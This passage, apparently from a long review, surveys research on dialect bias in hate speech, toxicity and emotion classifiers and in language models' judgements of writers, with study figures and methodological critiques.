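Dorn and colleagues instead used a dialect density measure. They searched each tweet for about 15 features, scored each feature from 0 to 1 and took the average. This lets researchers see which features produced a score. In their Los Angeles data, density correlated strongly (0.68) with the African American share of the neighbourhood. They counted a tweet as dense in AAE from 0.07 upwards, a low threshold, since one feature out of 15 at full strength contributes 0.067. The list includes the n-word and compounds with "ass", so a tweet can come close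 to the cut-off on one of those alone.

Some of the density features also depend on software that identifies each word's grammatical role, which is less accurate on AAE. When Blodgett and colleagues tested a leading parser, it identified 80% of the grammatical relations they had marked in White-aligned tweets and 64% of those in AAE tweets. Dorn and colleagues modified several searches for this reason, though some errors surely remain.

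Another problem arises before dialect is measured, because researchers often discard tweets that a program identifies as non-English. Blodgett and colleagues found that one popular program, langid.py, classed 13.2% of tweets from AAE-aligned users as non-English, compared with 7.6% from White-aligned users. They read 300 of the tweets that this program and Twitter's own had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. A study of public opinion that filters tweets this way loses the views of AAE-aligned users at nearly twice the rate of White-aligned users.

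### Classifiers trained on five datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used the 2016 model to compare classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets, including the Davidson and Founta datasets that Sap and colleagues also examined. Each classifier was a simple logistic regression on words and short phrases. The researchers ran all five on tweets from users whose vocabulary was, on average, at least 80% African American (1.1 million tweets) or at least 80% white (14.5 million). The table shows what share of each group's tweets the classifiers assigned to the main hostile categories.

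| Training data | Label | AAE-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta, 2018 | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

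The datasets came from different teams with different search terms, definitions and annotators. The annotators of the 2016 Waseem dataset were feminist and anti-racist activists, yet a classifier trained on their labels still labeled AAE-aligned tweets sexist twice as often as White-aligned ones. One careless group of crowd workers is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap. The gap reversed only for racism in the Waseem and Hovy data, where the classifier labeled 0.3% of White-aligned tweets and 0.1% of AAE-aligned tweets racist.

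These are flagging rates, and the tweets have no labels to show which flags were mistakes. Because the two groups might use different words, Davidson and colleagues ran a second experiment on tweets that all contained the same word. Among tweets with the "-a" spelling of the n-word, the gap in how often tweets were classified as hate speech almost vanished or reversed. The Founta classifier classified 91% of the AAE-aligned tweets and 93% of the White-aligned ones as hateful, and the figures for the Davidson classifier were 58% and 65%. Among tweets with the b-word, by contrast, the Founta classifier classified 7.4% of AAE-aligned tweets and 2.7% of White-aligned ones as hateful.

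Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much these two words contribute to the gap. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of AAE-aligned tweets and 0.15% of White-aligned ones. If the Davidson classifier labels 58% of those AAE-aligned tweets as hate speech, they add 1.3 percentage points to the AAE-aligned rate, while the word adds only 0.1 points to the White-aligned rate. The difference of 1.2 points is two-fifths of the total gap of 3.0 points. The same calculation gives nearly two-fifths for "hateful" in the Founta data. For "offensive" and "abusive", the two words together explain at most a fifth of the gap. Other swearwords, real hostility or harmless features of AAE may explain some of the remainder, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

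Ghimire ran the same kind of comparison on toxic-bert, an open toxicity model from Unitary, using 10,000 tweets per dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for MAE. The average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005, a ratio of almost nine. This fits with the uneven use of the n-word, though Ghimire did not test for that. The median toxicity score for AAE tweets was about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets pulls up the average, and a typical AAE tweet would not be flagged at any ordinary threshold.

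Ghimire also plotted what the paper calls a false positive curve, the share of tweets flagged at each threshold from 0 to 1. The AAE line lies above the MAE line everywhere except at the two ends, so a moderator can't close the gap by choosing a different single threshold for everyone. But Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and the paper acknowledges that some presumably were not. The curve therefore shows flag rates, and the actual false positive rates could be closer together or further apart.

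Toxicity models also influence which text newer language models are trained on. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for selecting training text, including toxicity filters, and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAE pages than MAE ones. However, they counted a page as AAE if its probability of being AAE was at least 0.8, and when they checked texts in that range from another web collection, most had no AAE features. Some of the "AAE" pages that the filters removed may have been lists of search terms, which a filter should remove.

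### Six tools, with controls for grammar and meaning

Resende and colleagues added controls to try to narrow down the explanation. They compared three toxicity tools (Perspective and two versions of Detoxify) with three sentiment tools (VADER, TextBlob and Flair). TextBlob, like VADER, works from a word list, and Flair is a trained model. The texts were 500 tweets, captions from 634 YouTube film reviews, and two sets of interview transcripts, one with African American speakers and one with white speakers from Ohio. They chose reviews in which one person discussed an acclaimed film, so that neither bad films nor arguments would raise the scores.

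The researchers measured dialect by counting expressions from *Black Talk*, a dictionary by Geneva Smitherman with more than 1,800 entries. On Twitter, the highest-scoring fifth of tweets without any of these expressions had Perspective scores of at least 0.25. For tweets with at least one, that cutoff was about 0.55, above many researchers' thresholds for toxicity. The two word-list tools showed smaller differences.

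The team then used regression to control for parts of speech and for categories from LIWC, a program that counts words related to topics such as anger, sex or swearing. Tweets with more AAE expressions still received higher scores from Perspective (a coefficient of 0.22), the original Detoxify (0.18) and VADER's measure of negativity (0.09). Each coefficient compares the tweets with the most of a feature to those with the least. The coefficients for swearing were much larger, at 0.86 for Perspective and 0.95 for Detoxify.

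Results for the "unbiased" version of Detoxify were mixed. AAE expressions had no significant effect on its scores on Twitter, but they did have one in the film reviews (0.13) and the interviews (0.21), where the team had not expected it. Tweets that the 2016 dialect model classed as AAE still scored slightly higher (0.08) after all the controls. A developer who tested only the effect of listed expressions on tweets could easily have concluded that the bias was gone.

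The same regression provides some evidence about informal language. LIWC's broad category of informal language raised the scores of all three toxicity tools, by 0.44 for Perspective and 0.95 for the unbiased Detoxify. Its narrower category of internet abbreviations lowered them by almost the same amounts. The broad category includes the narrow one, so "lol" counts in both and the two effects may roughly cancel out. A swearword also counts twice, but both effects raise the score. This suggests that swearing raises a casual writer's scores far more than abbreviations do, although 500 tweets are too few to be sure. Resende and colleagues also report that their results barely changed when they left out texts with swearwords, so swearing can't fully explain the AAE gap.

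Finally, they looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores, one from the top 2.5% and one from the bottom 2.5%. A language model judged the similarity. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score contained more AAE expressions in 77% of 243 pairs, and fewer in 12%. In the film reviews, the figures were 48% and 37% of 568 pairs. They found no suitable pairs on Twitter. The similarity threshold was loose (0.5 on a scale where 1 is identical), so many pairs probably shared a subject without making the same point.

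The dictionary count is the study's weakest part. The interviews with African Americans contain 0.96 listed expressions per sentence, and those with white Ohioans contain 0.97. In the film reviews, the rate is 1.03 both for speakers the researchers took to be African American and for the others. The groups clearly differ only on Twitter, with 1.49 per tweet for AAE and 1.04 for MAE. Many dictionary entries must be everyday words or phrases with an additional AAE meaning, and a simple count doesn't separate the two uses. The results for the interviews and reviews may therefore have little to do with dialect. The Twitter results are more convincing because the tweets' dialect labels came from a separate source.

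### Emotion in Los Angeles tweets

Unlike these teams, Dorn and colleagues had people read posts and judge how they should be scored, which makes theirs the most informative large study of sentiment. They started with 5.8 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. After dropping tweets with links and those of five words or fewer, they measured the dialect density of the remaining 2.7 million and chose 875 for labelling, about half of them dense in AAE.

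Twelve annotators, four of whom co-wrote the study, divided up the tweets and labelled each of seven emotions as absent, slightly present or strongly present. For the AAE tweets, the researchers used only the labels from the three annotators who spoke AAE, and about a quarter of those tweets had just one annotator. For the other tweets, they used everyone's labels, with an average of 3.4 annotators per tweet. The three AAE speakers agreed well with one another about anger (0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and moderately about joy (0.50).

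SpanEmo's false positive rate for anger, measured against these labels, was 25% on MAE tweets and 60% on AAE tweets. Social scientists still use SpanEmo, which Dorn and colleagues found in three of the 21 emotion papers they collected from four conferences in 2023 and 2024.

The rates depend on the threshold the researchers chose. They counted an emotion as present if its score was 0.05 or more, which is very low on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher threshold would reduce both rates, but the published results don't show how it would affect the gap between them. A political scientist who uses SpanEmo with a threshold of 0.5 should expect a false alarm rate below 60%.

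GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made fewer mistakes than SpanEmo but had a larger relative gap. Its false positive rate for anger was 2.8 times as high on AAE tweets as on MAE tweets. Since its average rate was 12%, this implies roughly 7% for MAE and 20% for AAE, a difference of about 13 percentage points, compared with 35 for SpanEmo. The difference in percentage points matters more to a researcher who counts angry posts, so GPT-4o-mini would distort the count less. The gap persisted even though the prompt specified the emotions "intended by the author".

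Both models also missed joy more often in AAE tweets than in MAE tweets, GPT-4o-mini four times as often and SpanEmo 1.8 times as often. Together with the false detections of anger, these errors would make a neighbourhood or movement that writes in AAE look considerably unhappier than it is.

Using different annotators for the two groups affects these comparisons. The AAE speakers generally saw more emotion than the other annotators did, including more anger and more joy. Because they labelled more tweets as angry, a classifier had fewer chances to raise a false alarm, so the anger gap probably looks smaller than it would with uniform labelling. They also gave the classifier more joy to miss in the AAE tweets, which may explain some of the fourfold gap in joy and makes that result less reliable than the one for anger.

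Dorn and colleagues also examined which dialect features were associated with which labels. Compounds with "ass" had the strongest average association with the models' labels (0.24), followed by the n-word (0.20) and verbs without the "-s" ending, as in "she want a recount" (0.19). Dropping the "-s" is an inoffensive grammatical feature, so its high ranking suggests that the models respond to more than swearing. The averages exclude associations that were not statistically significant, which makes all of them look stronger. Together, the features explained between 15% and 27% of the variation in the models' anger labels.

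The neighbourhood results use the full 2.7 million tweets but no labels. Across five models, the median correlation between predicted anger and the African American share of a neighbourhood was 0.27. The correlation with the white share was stronger, at −0.51. Three of the five models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek small enough to run on millions of tweets, agreed with the human annotators barely more than expected by chance. GPT-4o-mini is not included because the researchers could afford to run it on only 2,500 tweets. A map of "public anger" in Los Angeles based on these predictions would show the same correlations, but the labelled sample gives good reason to distrust it.

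Three people can't represent all AAE speakers, so the researchers call their labels "silver" rather than "gold". Slang from 2014 has since spread or died out, and newer language models have been trained on far more text. The study is good evidence about tools researchers used in the mid-2020s, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate of a current model on current political posts.

### Sampling and measured error in Nigeria

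How researchers select posts can change the measured error more than the choice of classifier does. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *NaijaHate* with tweets from Nigeria, where people write in Nigerian English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Yoruba and mixtures of these. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users and had four Nigerian annotators label 35,976 of them. The labeled tweets included 30,000 chosen at random, of which 0.16% were hateful, and about 2,000 that the classifiers under study had scored highly, of which half were hateful.

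The study measured performance by average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks hateful tweets above all the others. Perspective scored 60.2 out of 100 on the high-scoring tweets, which other classifiers had picked out, and 4.3 on the random ones. The study's own best classifier, adapted to Nigerian Twitter, reached 83 to 90 on selected samples but only 34 on the random one. Much of the drop is due to the scarcity of hateful tweets in the random sample. Ranking by chance would score about 50 on the high-scoring tweets and 0.16 on the random ones, so Perspective was barely better than chance on the former and far better on the latter, though still not good enough to be of much use.

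When hateful tweets are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong. Consider a hypothetical classifier that catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a sample of 1,000 tweets, half of them hateful, it flags 400 correctly and 25 wrongly, so 94% of its flags are right. In 100,000 random Nigerian tweets, 160 of them hateful, the same classifier flags 128 correctly and 4,992 wrongly, so fewer than 3% are right. The second figure is what matters for writers of harmless posts, because platforms deal with ordinary traffic.

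Tonneau and colleagues tested a classifier trained on political tweets from the EndSARS protests against police violence and the 2023 presidential election. It scored 70.5 on other tweets from that dataset and 1.9 on the random sample. A classifier that performs well on posts from a heated campaign may be almost useless on everyday posts. The study measured how well classifiers find hate but did not compare false positive rates between Pidgin and standard English, so it can't show whether Pidgin speakers are wrongly flagged more often.

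### Hostile content, missing labels and race

The figures in Davidson and colleagues limit how far real differences in hostility could explain the higher scores of AAE-aligned tweets in these collections. The Founta classifier labelled 17.8% of AAE-aligned tweets and 8.0% of White-aligned tweets as abusive, so its false positive rate on White-aligned tweets was at most about 8%. If its false positive rate on AAE-aligned tweets was no higher than that, at least 10.7% of them must have been abusive, even if it detected every abusive tweet. Founta and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. Greater hostility could therefore explain the gap only if AAE-aligned tweets were abusive several times as often as that, or if "abusive" meant little more than "contains swearing".

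This makes it likely that bias explains some of the gap, but it doesn't show how much. Measuring that share requires people to read the posts, and Dorn and colleagues' 875 tweets are the only sample in these dialect comparisons that people read. Auditors can also hold the content fixed by comparing matched sentences, though people may never have posted those sentences.

The comparisons are also circular, because words such as the n-word raise both the 2016 model's AAE probability and a toxicity classifier's score. Selecting tweets with a high AAE probability therefore selects more tweets that contain those words, and Davidson and colleagues warn that this may enlarge the gap. A tweet that complains about a tax bill using AAE grammar but no slang is less likely to be included in the AAE group. The comparisons may therefore exaggerate the average penalty for AAE and miss errors that affect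 its less conspicuous forms.

The collections also leave out much political speech. Blodgett and colleagues wanted casual conversation, so they removed retweets, tweets with links or with three or more hashtags, and all tweets by users with 1,000 or more followers. Activists and candidates rely on links, retweets, hashtags and large followings.

The comparisons also do not measure race. Black and Hispanic Americans were over-represented on Twitter in its early years, as Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) note in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, but no author in the tweet collections stated their race. A gap between dialects is therefore a poor estimate of the gap between racial groups. When Sap and colleagues used tweets from people who had reported their own race, the gap between racial groups was smaller than the gap between dialects.

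## Tests with matched sentences

Matched sentences rule out the possibility that one collection of posts scores higher because it is angrier. An auditor changes only a sentence's dialect, its spelling or a single word, and runs both versions through the classifier. Suppose "they raise the rent every spring" scores 0.10 for toxicity and "they be raising the rent every spring" scores 0.35. The subject and the complaint are the same, so they cannot explain the difference.

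The auditor repeats this for many pairs and either averages the differences or picks a threshold and counts how often the verdict changes. Suppose a classifier runs on 1,000 harmless sentences, each written in both dialects, and flags 60 only in AAE and 20 only in MAE. Its false positive rate is then 4 percentage points higher for AAE. If dialect made no difference, those 80 sentences would split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries (McNemar's test). The method also avoids the circularity of sorting tweets by their slang, because the auditor decides which features each pair contains.

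### Slurs, swearing and the names of groups

The best-known set of such sentences is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which contains 3,728 short English test cases for hate speech classifiers. The team first asked 21 staff at 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor online hate, what moderation systems get wrong. One interviewee described systems flagging posts that quoted a hateful post to call out its author. The team made each harmless case differ as little as possible from a hateful one, as with "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". Five annotators judged every case, and the team dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

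The tests covered two classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, along with Perspective and the commercial product SiftNinja. The table shows the share of cases each system flagged as hateful.

| Type of case | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with a slur | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |
| Harmless, with a reclaimed slur | 60% | 67% | 72% | 82% |
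| Hateful, with swearing | 83% | 73% | 100% | 1% |
| Harmless, with swearing | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Harmless, quotes hate to condemn it | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Harmless, refers to hate to condemn it | 71% | 70% | 82% | 21% |

All four systems flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The comparison is rough because the two rows may contain different mixes of slurs, but the figures give no evidence that the systems could distinguish the two uses. One of the harmless cases is "We fought hard for queer rights", which could come from a campaign speech.

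The systems did far better with swearing. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) suggest in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that this is because training data contains plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs that express solidarity. The result doesn't contradict Resende and colleagues' finding that swearing sharply raises toxicity scores, since the labels in *HateCheck* concern hate. A classifier can rate a curse about forgotten keys as very rude without classifying it as an attack on a group.

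The classifiers did almost as badly on sentences that condemn hate as on reclaimed slurs. Perspective also flagged 96% of sentences that negate a hateful idea, like "We shouldn't let immigrants suffer". SiftNinja flagged only about a fifth of the condemnations, but it also caught 10% or less of plainly worded hate, such as calling a group "scum", because it rarely flagged anything without a slur. The other three systems would likely have flagged a voter who quoted a candidate's slur to denounce it.

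The error rates also depend on how hate is defined. Röttger and colleagues count only abuse of protected groups, such as those based on race, religion or disability, so they label "Death to all capitalists" non-hateful. Many platforms would want to remove that sentence anyway, under a rule against threats. Under the study's definition, Perspective wrongly flagged 37% of abuse aimed at unprotected groups.

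Perspective's developers later introduced a new model, and other companies now sell moderation services. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, checked whether the old faults remained in five services: Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API. They sent these services about five million queries between March and August 2024. Only one of their three experiments used matched sentences, which differed in the group they named but not in dialect.

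For that experiment they took sentences from templates by Dixon and colleagues and from HateXplain, a set of labelled posts, and swapped a term for a minority with the corresponding term for the majority. This gave about 35,000 pairs. Most minority terms raised the scores, though often only slightly. The effect was strongest for "gay", which scored 0.24 higher on average than its majority counterpart, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5. Terms for women and Black people had small effects, and terms for Latino people usually lowered the score a little. OpenAI's service seemed the least affected overall.

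The swaps moved the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones, which makes sense because hateful sentences already score near the maximum. Hartmann and colleagues also noticed a possible source of the association in HateXplain, where 85% of the sentences that contain a neutral term for one of these minorities are labeled as hate.

The team then used a technique called SHAP to find the words behind the services' mistakes. SHAP masks words in many different combinations, records how the score changes, and gives each word a share of the total. This makes it a sort of matched test for individual words. Both common spellings of the n-word and "jews" were among the five strongest contributors to OpenAI's false positives on HateXplain.

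Two of the researchers also read 928 texts that the services had flagged but that were labeled harmless in the datasets. Condemnations of hate made up 6% to 9% of each service's errors. Reclaimed language made up 10% for OpenAI, 6% for Amazon, 4% for Microsoft and none for Google or Perspective. The researchers attributed between 1% and 7% to dialect. These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags reclaimed slurs. Perspective's zero also doesn't establish that it handles reclaimed slurs well, because the researchers put 23% of its errors in a separate category for slurs, the highest share of any service.

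The two readers considered 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms hateful and were unsure about another 11%, so Perspective may have classified some of them correctly. Any audit that counts errors against someone else's labels has this weakness, which matched sentences avoid.

All these tests put a loaded word into a sentence of mostly standard English. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, studied AAE itself and compared how grammar and word choice affected hate speech classifiers. Their results were similar across categories of grammar. This suggests that word choice mattered more to those classifiers than constructions such as habitual "be", which is consistent with the annotation experiments, where slurs and swearing played a large part.

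### Spelling and grammar

An auditor needs the same text in several dialects to isolate the effect of grammar and spelling. The largest recent set, from *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), has 4,616 texts in MAE and a version of each in AAE and in Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. The texts are prompts for image generators. None is a political post or part of a conversation, so any lesson for moderating political talk is an extrapolation.

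About half of the prompts describe harmless scenes, such as a boy on a skateboard, and the rest describe violent, sexual or otherwise harmful ones. Kim and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.4 write the dialect versions. They then ran all the prompts through three filters that classify prompts as safe or unsafe: NSFW-T, an open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation API. The table shows the percentage of prompts each filter flagged.

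| Variety | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 15.6 | 71.6 | 3.8 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| AAE | 32.4 | 88.1 | 8.1 | 52.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 76.1 | 2.8 | 45.2 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 74.1 | 8.6 | 41.9 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 69.4 | 1.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 73.2 | 6.5 | 41.7 | 25.4 |

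NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in MAE. It also caught more of the harmful ones, by nearly the same number of percentage points, which resembles the effect of lowering the threshold for AAE alone. OpenAI's service flagged about 0.2% of harmless prompts whatever the dialect, but it missed more harmful prompts in AAE and Jamaican English than in MAE. Speakers of a dialect can therefore get more false alarms from one filter and less protection from another. NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts less often in Jamaican English than in MAE, so nonstandard English does not always score worse.

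A filter might react to any unfamiliar spelling, with no particular response to dialect. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typing errors to the MAE prompts. To make the comparison fair, they used CLIP, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They kept adding typos until the damaged prompt was as far from the original as the dialect version was. Then they subtracted the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect:

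dialect-specific effect = (dialect flag rate − MAE flag rate) − (typo flag rate − MAE flag rate)

Dialect raised the NSFW-T filter's flag rate for harmless AAE prompts by 16.8 points, while the typo control raised it by 0.03, so unusual spelling in general explains almost none of the increase. For LatentGuard, dialect raised the flag rate on the same prompts by 4.3 points and typos raised it by 3.1, which leaves only 1.2 points for AAE in particular. OpenAI's detection of harmful prompts fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English, but typos account for 2.8 of those points, which leaves 1.8 for the dialect.

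Random typos are also an imperfect control for harmful prompts, because they break up the words that mark a prompt as harmful. In one example, a description of a "grotesque, fleshy monster" scored 0.77 on NSFW-T in MAE, 0.84 in AAE and 0.13 with typos. The typos had garbled both adjectives, while the AAE version left them intact. Across all harmful prompts, typos matched to AAE lowered NSFW-T's detection rate by 3.8 points, so subtracting the typo effect increases a dialect effect of 16.5 points to a reported gap of 20.2. The results for harmless prompts are easier to trust because those prompts contain fewer such words.

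Indian English barely changed NSFW-T's flag rates, and Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that filters don't penalise unfamiliar grammar as such. But the Indian English versions of the harmful prompts were almost identical to the originals (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match), so there was little difference for the filters to detect.

In a smaller test outside English, OpenAI's service flagged 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian. It also flagged slightly fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic. Dialect made no noticeable difference to how often it flagged harmless prompts in either language.

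### Hostile labels and negative traits

Researchers have tested how language models judge a text and how they judge the person who wrote it. A moderator would ask whether a post is hateful, while an employer would be more likely to ask whether its writer is aggressive. Readers can easily mistake results about writers for results about texts.

Sabadin and colleagues tested how five open systems label texts from *HateCheck* and from versions of it in ten other languages, with cases that native speakers wrote or checked. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models (PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard). The researchers compared two sets of sentences. The first contained harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as condemnations of hate, mentions of minority groups and, in English, reclaimed slurs. The second contained hateful statements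 with no slur, swearword or open insult.

In English, the word list flagged 53% of the harmless sentences and missed 61% of the hateful ones. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 26% and missed 9%, while PolyGuard flagged 61% and missed under 1%. Guard models catch veiled hate that the word list misses, but they still flag many harmless sentences that resemble hate. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of reclaimed slurs, only a modest improvement on the 60% to 82% flagged by the systems in the original test.

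Because each system has its own threshold, Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each one ranks the sentences. They used the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In English, the toxicity classifier reached 0.52, the larger Qwen3Guard 0.84 and PolyGuard 0.87. Individual annotators who had checked the sentences reached 0.99 on a comparable measure. Their score is high partly because Röttger and colleagues had discarded cases on which people disagreed.

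The result most relevant to informal writing is for Hindi in Latin letters, which is how many people type it online. All three guard models scored 0.54 on it, while native speakers scored 0.92. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the hateful sentences but flagged only 20% of the harmless ones, its lowest false positive rate in any language. Anyone who checked only false positives would have concluded that the model worked best for Hindi writers.

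All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops moderation systems, and their paper recommends the approach Tuteliq is pursuing, which is to detect what a message does rather than which words it contains. They used public data and openly available models, so others can check the figures. However, they didn't test whether their preferred approach does any better. A more serious limitation is that developers built these guard models to screen requests to chatbots, not to detect hate speech in posts. The test also compared languages rather than AAE and MAE, and its look-alikes don't form one-to-one pairs with the hateful sentences.

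Research on how models judge writers, by contrast, uses closely matched pairs. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) took 2,019 AAE tweets with MAE translations and put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word for the two versions.

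Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, of which GPT-4 was the most advanced, so the results do not cover newer models. The adjectives that the older models linked most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy", "stupid", "rude" and "aggressive". When the prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. In hypothetical trials where a defendant's tweet was the sole evidence, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in MAE. The published rates combine matched and unmatched tweets, although Hofmann and colleagues report that both kinds gave consistent results.

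In controls much like the typo test, neither random noise nor Appalachian English, another stigmatised dialect, could account for the associations. Eight features of AAE, including habitual "be", "ain't" and the absent copula, each had an effect when tested separately. Grammar with no offensive words in it can therefore make a model's associations with the writer more negative. This goes further than anything Harris and colleagues found for hate speech classifiers, but it concerns a different kind of judgement.

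A 2026 follow-up allows a better sense of the size of such effects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences, each in MAE, AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and standard Nigerian English. The AAE and MAE versions came from the same collection that Hofmann and colleagues had used. The prompts presented the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective they calculated

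*q* = log *P*(adjective | AAE version) − log *P*(adjective | MAE version)

where *P* is the model's probability, adjusted for the adjective's length. For negative adjectives, *q* averaged 0.154. Since e^0.154 is about 1.17, a model was roughly 17% more likely to choose a negative adjective after the AAE version. If the original probability was 1%, it would become 1.17%.

Part of that may be confusion rather than prejudice. The models gave higher probabilities to both "dirty" and "clean" after AAE sentences, which is hard to explain as a stereotype. AAE was also much harder for them to predict than MAE, and varieties that were harder to predict tended to attract more negative adjectives, though this correlation of 0.92 rests on only four varieties. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the sentences with trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue, the scores still changed, and the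 effects of dialect were only modestly larger.

Dialect prejudice in language models is not confined to English. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers presented each pair to ten models as the work of two writers and had the models assign adjectives to one writer or the other. The score was

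bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit its opposite) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no consistent association. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated", but the models had to choose between two writers, so a faint preference that always went the same way would score as high as a strong one. The score measures consistency and is little evidence of how a model would treat a dialect text on its own.

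Of the six traits, friendliness is the closest to a judgement of hostility, and the findings on it conflict. In the adjective task, nine of the 14 statistically significant results linked dialect writers with unfriendliness. In a second task, the models matched writers with "chatty" or "distant" colleagues and treated dialect writers as friendlier. In the noise test, every model showed more bias against dialect than against standard German with half its words randomly altered, on every trait except friendliness.

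These results don't prove that a model will label a dialect text hostile, because a small shift in the odds of an adjective may not change a moderation model's choice between "violation" and "no violation". Trait associations and moderation labels can also differ. GPT-4 associated AAE writers with negative traits, while OpenAI's moderation service flagged fewer harmful prompts in AAE and no more harmless ones. Those are different systems from different years, but the contrast shows why auditors should test the label itself. The closest evidence of a hostile label is that GPT-4o-mini tended to find anger in AAE tweets that had none, but those tweets weren't matched.

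The trait studies are still worth taking seriously because, when a moderation prompt includes details about the account, as Meta's does, the traits a model attributes to the writer might affect its decision in a borderline case. Using a larger model won't necessarily help, since Hofmann et al. and Bui et al. both found that larger models within a family tended to show more dialect prejudice than smaller ones.

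### Invented sentences and uncertain translations

Most of the sentences in these tests are artificial. Röttger and colleagues generated about nine-tenths of their cases from templates, and the average case is only nine words long. Cases from the same template tend to pass or fail together, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 separate posts. Sabadin and colleagues had only about 20 templates per language for veiled hate, and they calculated that this clustering made the gap expected by chance between languages about 1.7 times as large.

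The test writers also preferred clear cases. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of *HateCheck* because their interviewees disagreed about when a joke is hateful. Jokes and sarcasm are common in political talk, and a classifier could pass every *HateCheck* case and still misread them.

Translating between dialects is harder because two versions seldom mean exactly the same thing. An auditor might translate "they be lying about the budget" as "they are lying about the budget", which loses the habitual meaning of "be". "They keep lying about the budget" is closer but sounds more exasperated. If the AAE version scores higher than the first translation, the cause could be dialect bias or the more serious accusation of habitual lying.

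Kim and colleagues used 23,080 machine translations that no native speaker had checked. One harmless prompt describes a boy on a skateboard performing a "dynamic jump trick". The AAE version has him "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and its score on NSFW-T rises from 0.05 to 0.92. "Sick" is general slang for "impressive", and a crude classifier could easily react to its literal meaning, so this false alarm doesn't show that the classifier responds to AAE grammar.

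The largest effect in that audit, the 28-point rise for harmless Chicano prompts, deserves particular caution because the translations may have changed the prompts' meaning. Their average CLIP similarity to the originals was 0.61, compared with 0.56 for two different MAE prompts from the same category. CLIP may handle dialect badly, though, in which case the low figure is no sign of altered meaning. Kim and colleagues also had a second language model translate everything back into MAE, and found hardly any change in toxicity or content. But a model that tidies up slang as it translates could remove the additions that this check is supposed to detect. Chicano English speakers could settle whether the meaning changed by reading a sample of the pairs.

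Human translation reduces this risk, but the two versions of a sentence can still differ in several ways at once. For example, Hofmann and colleagues print a pair with "they be feelin too real" in AAE and "they feel too real" in MAE. Both the grammar and the spelling differ, so the pair alone can't show which of them affected a model. Their separate tests of single features are more informative on that point than the full set of tweets.

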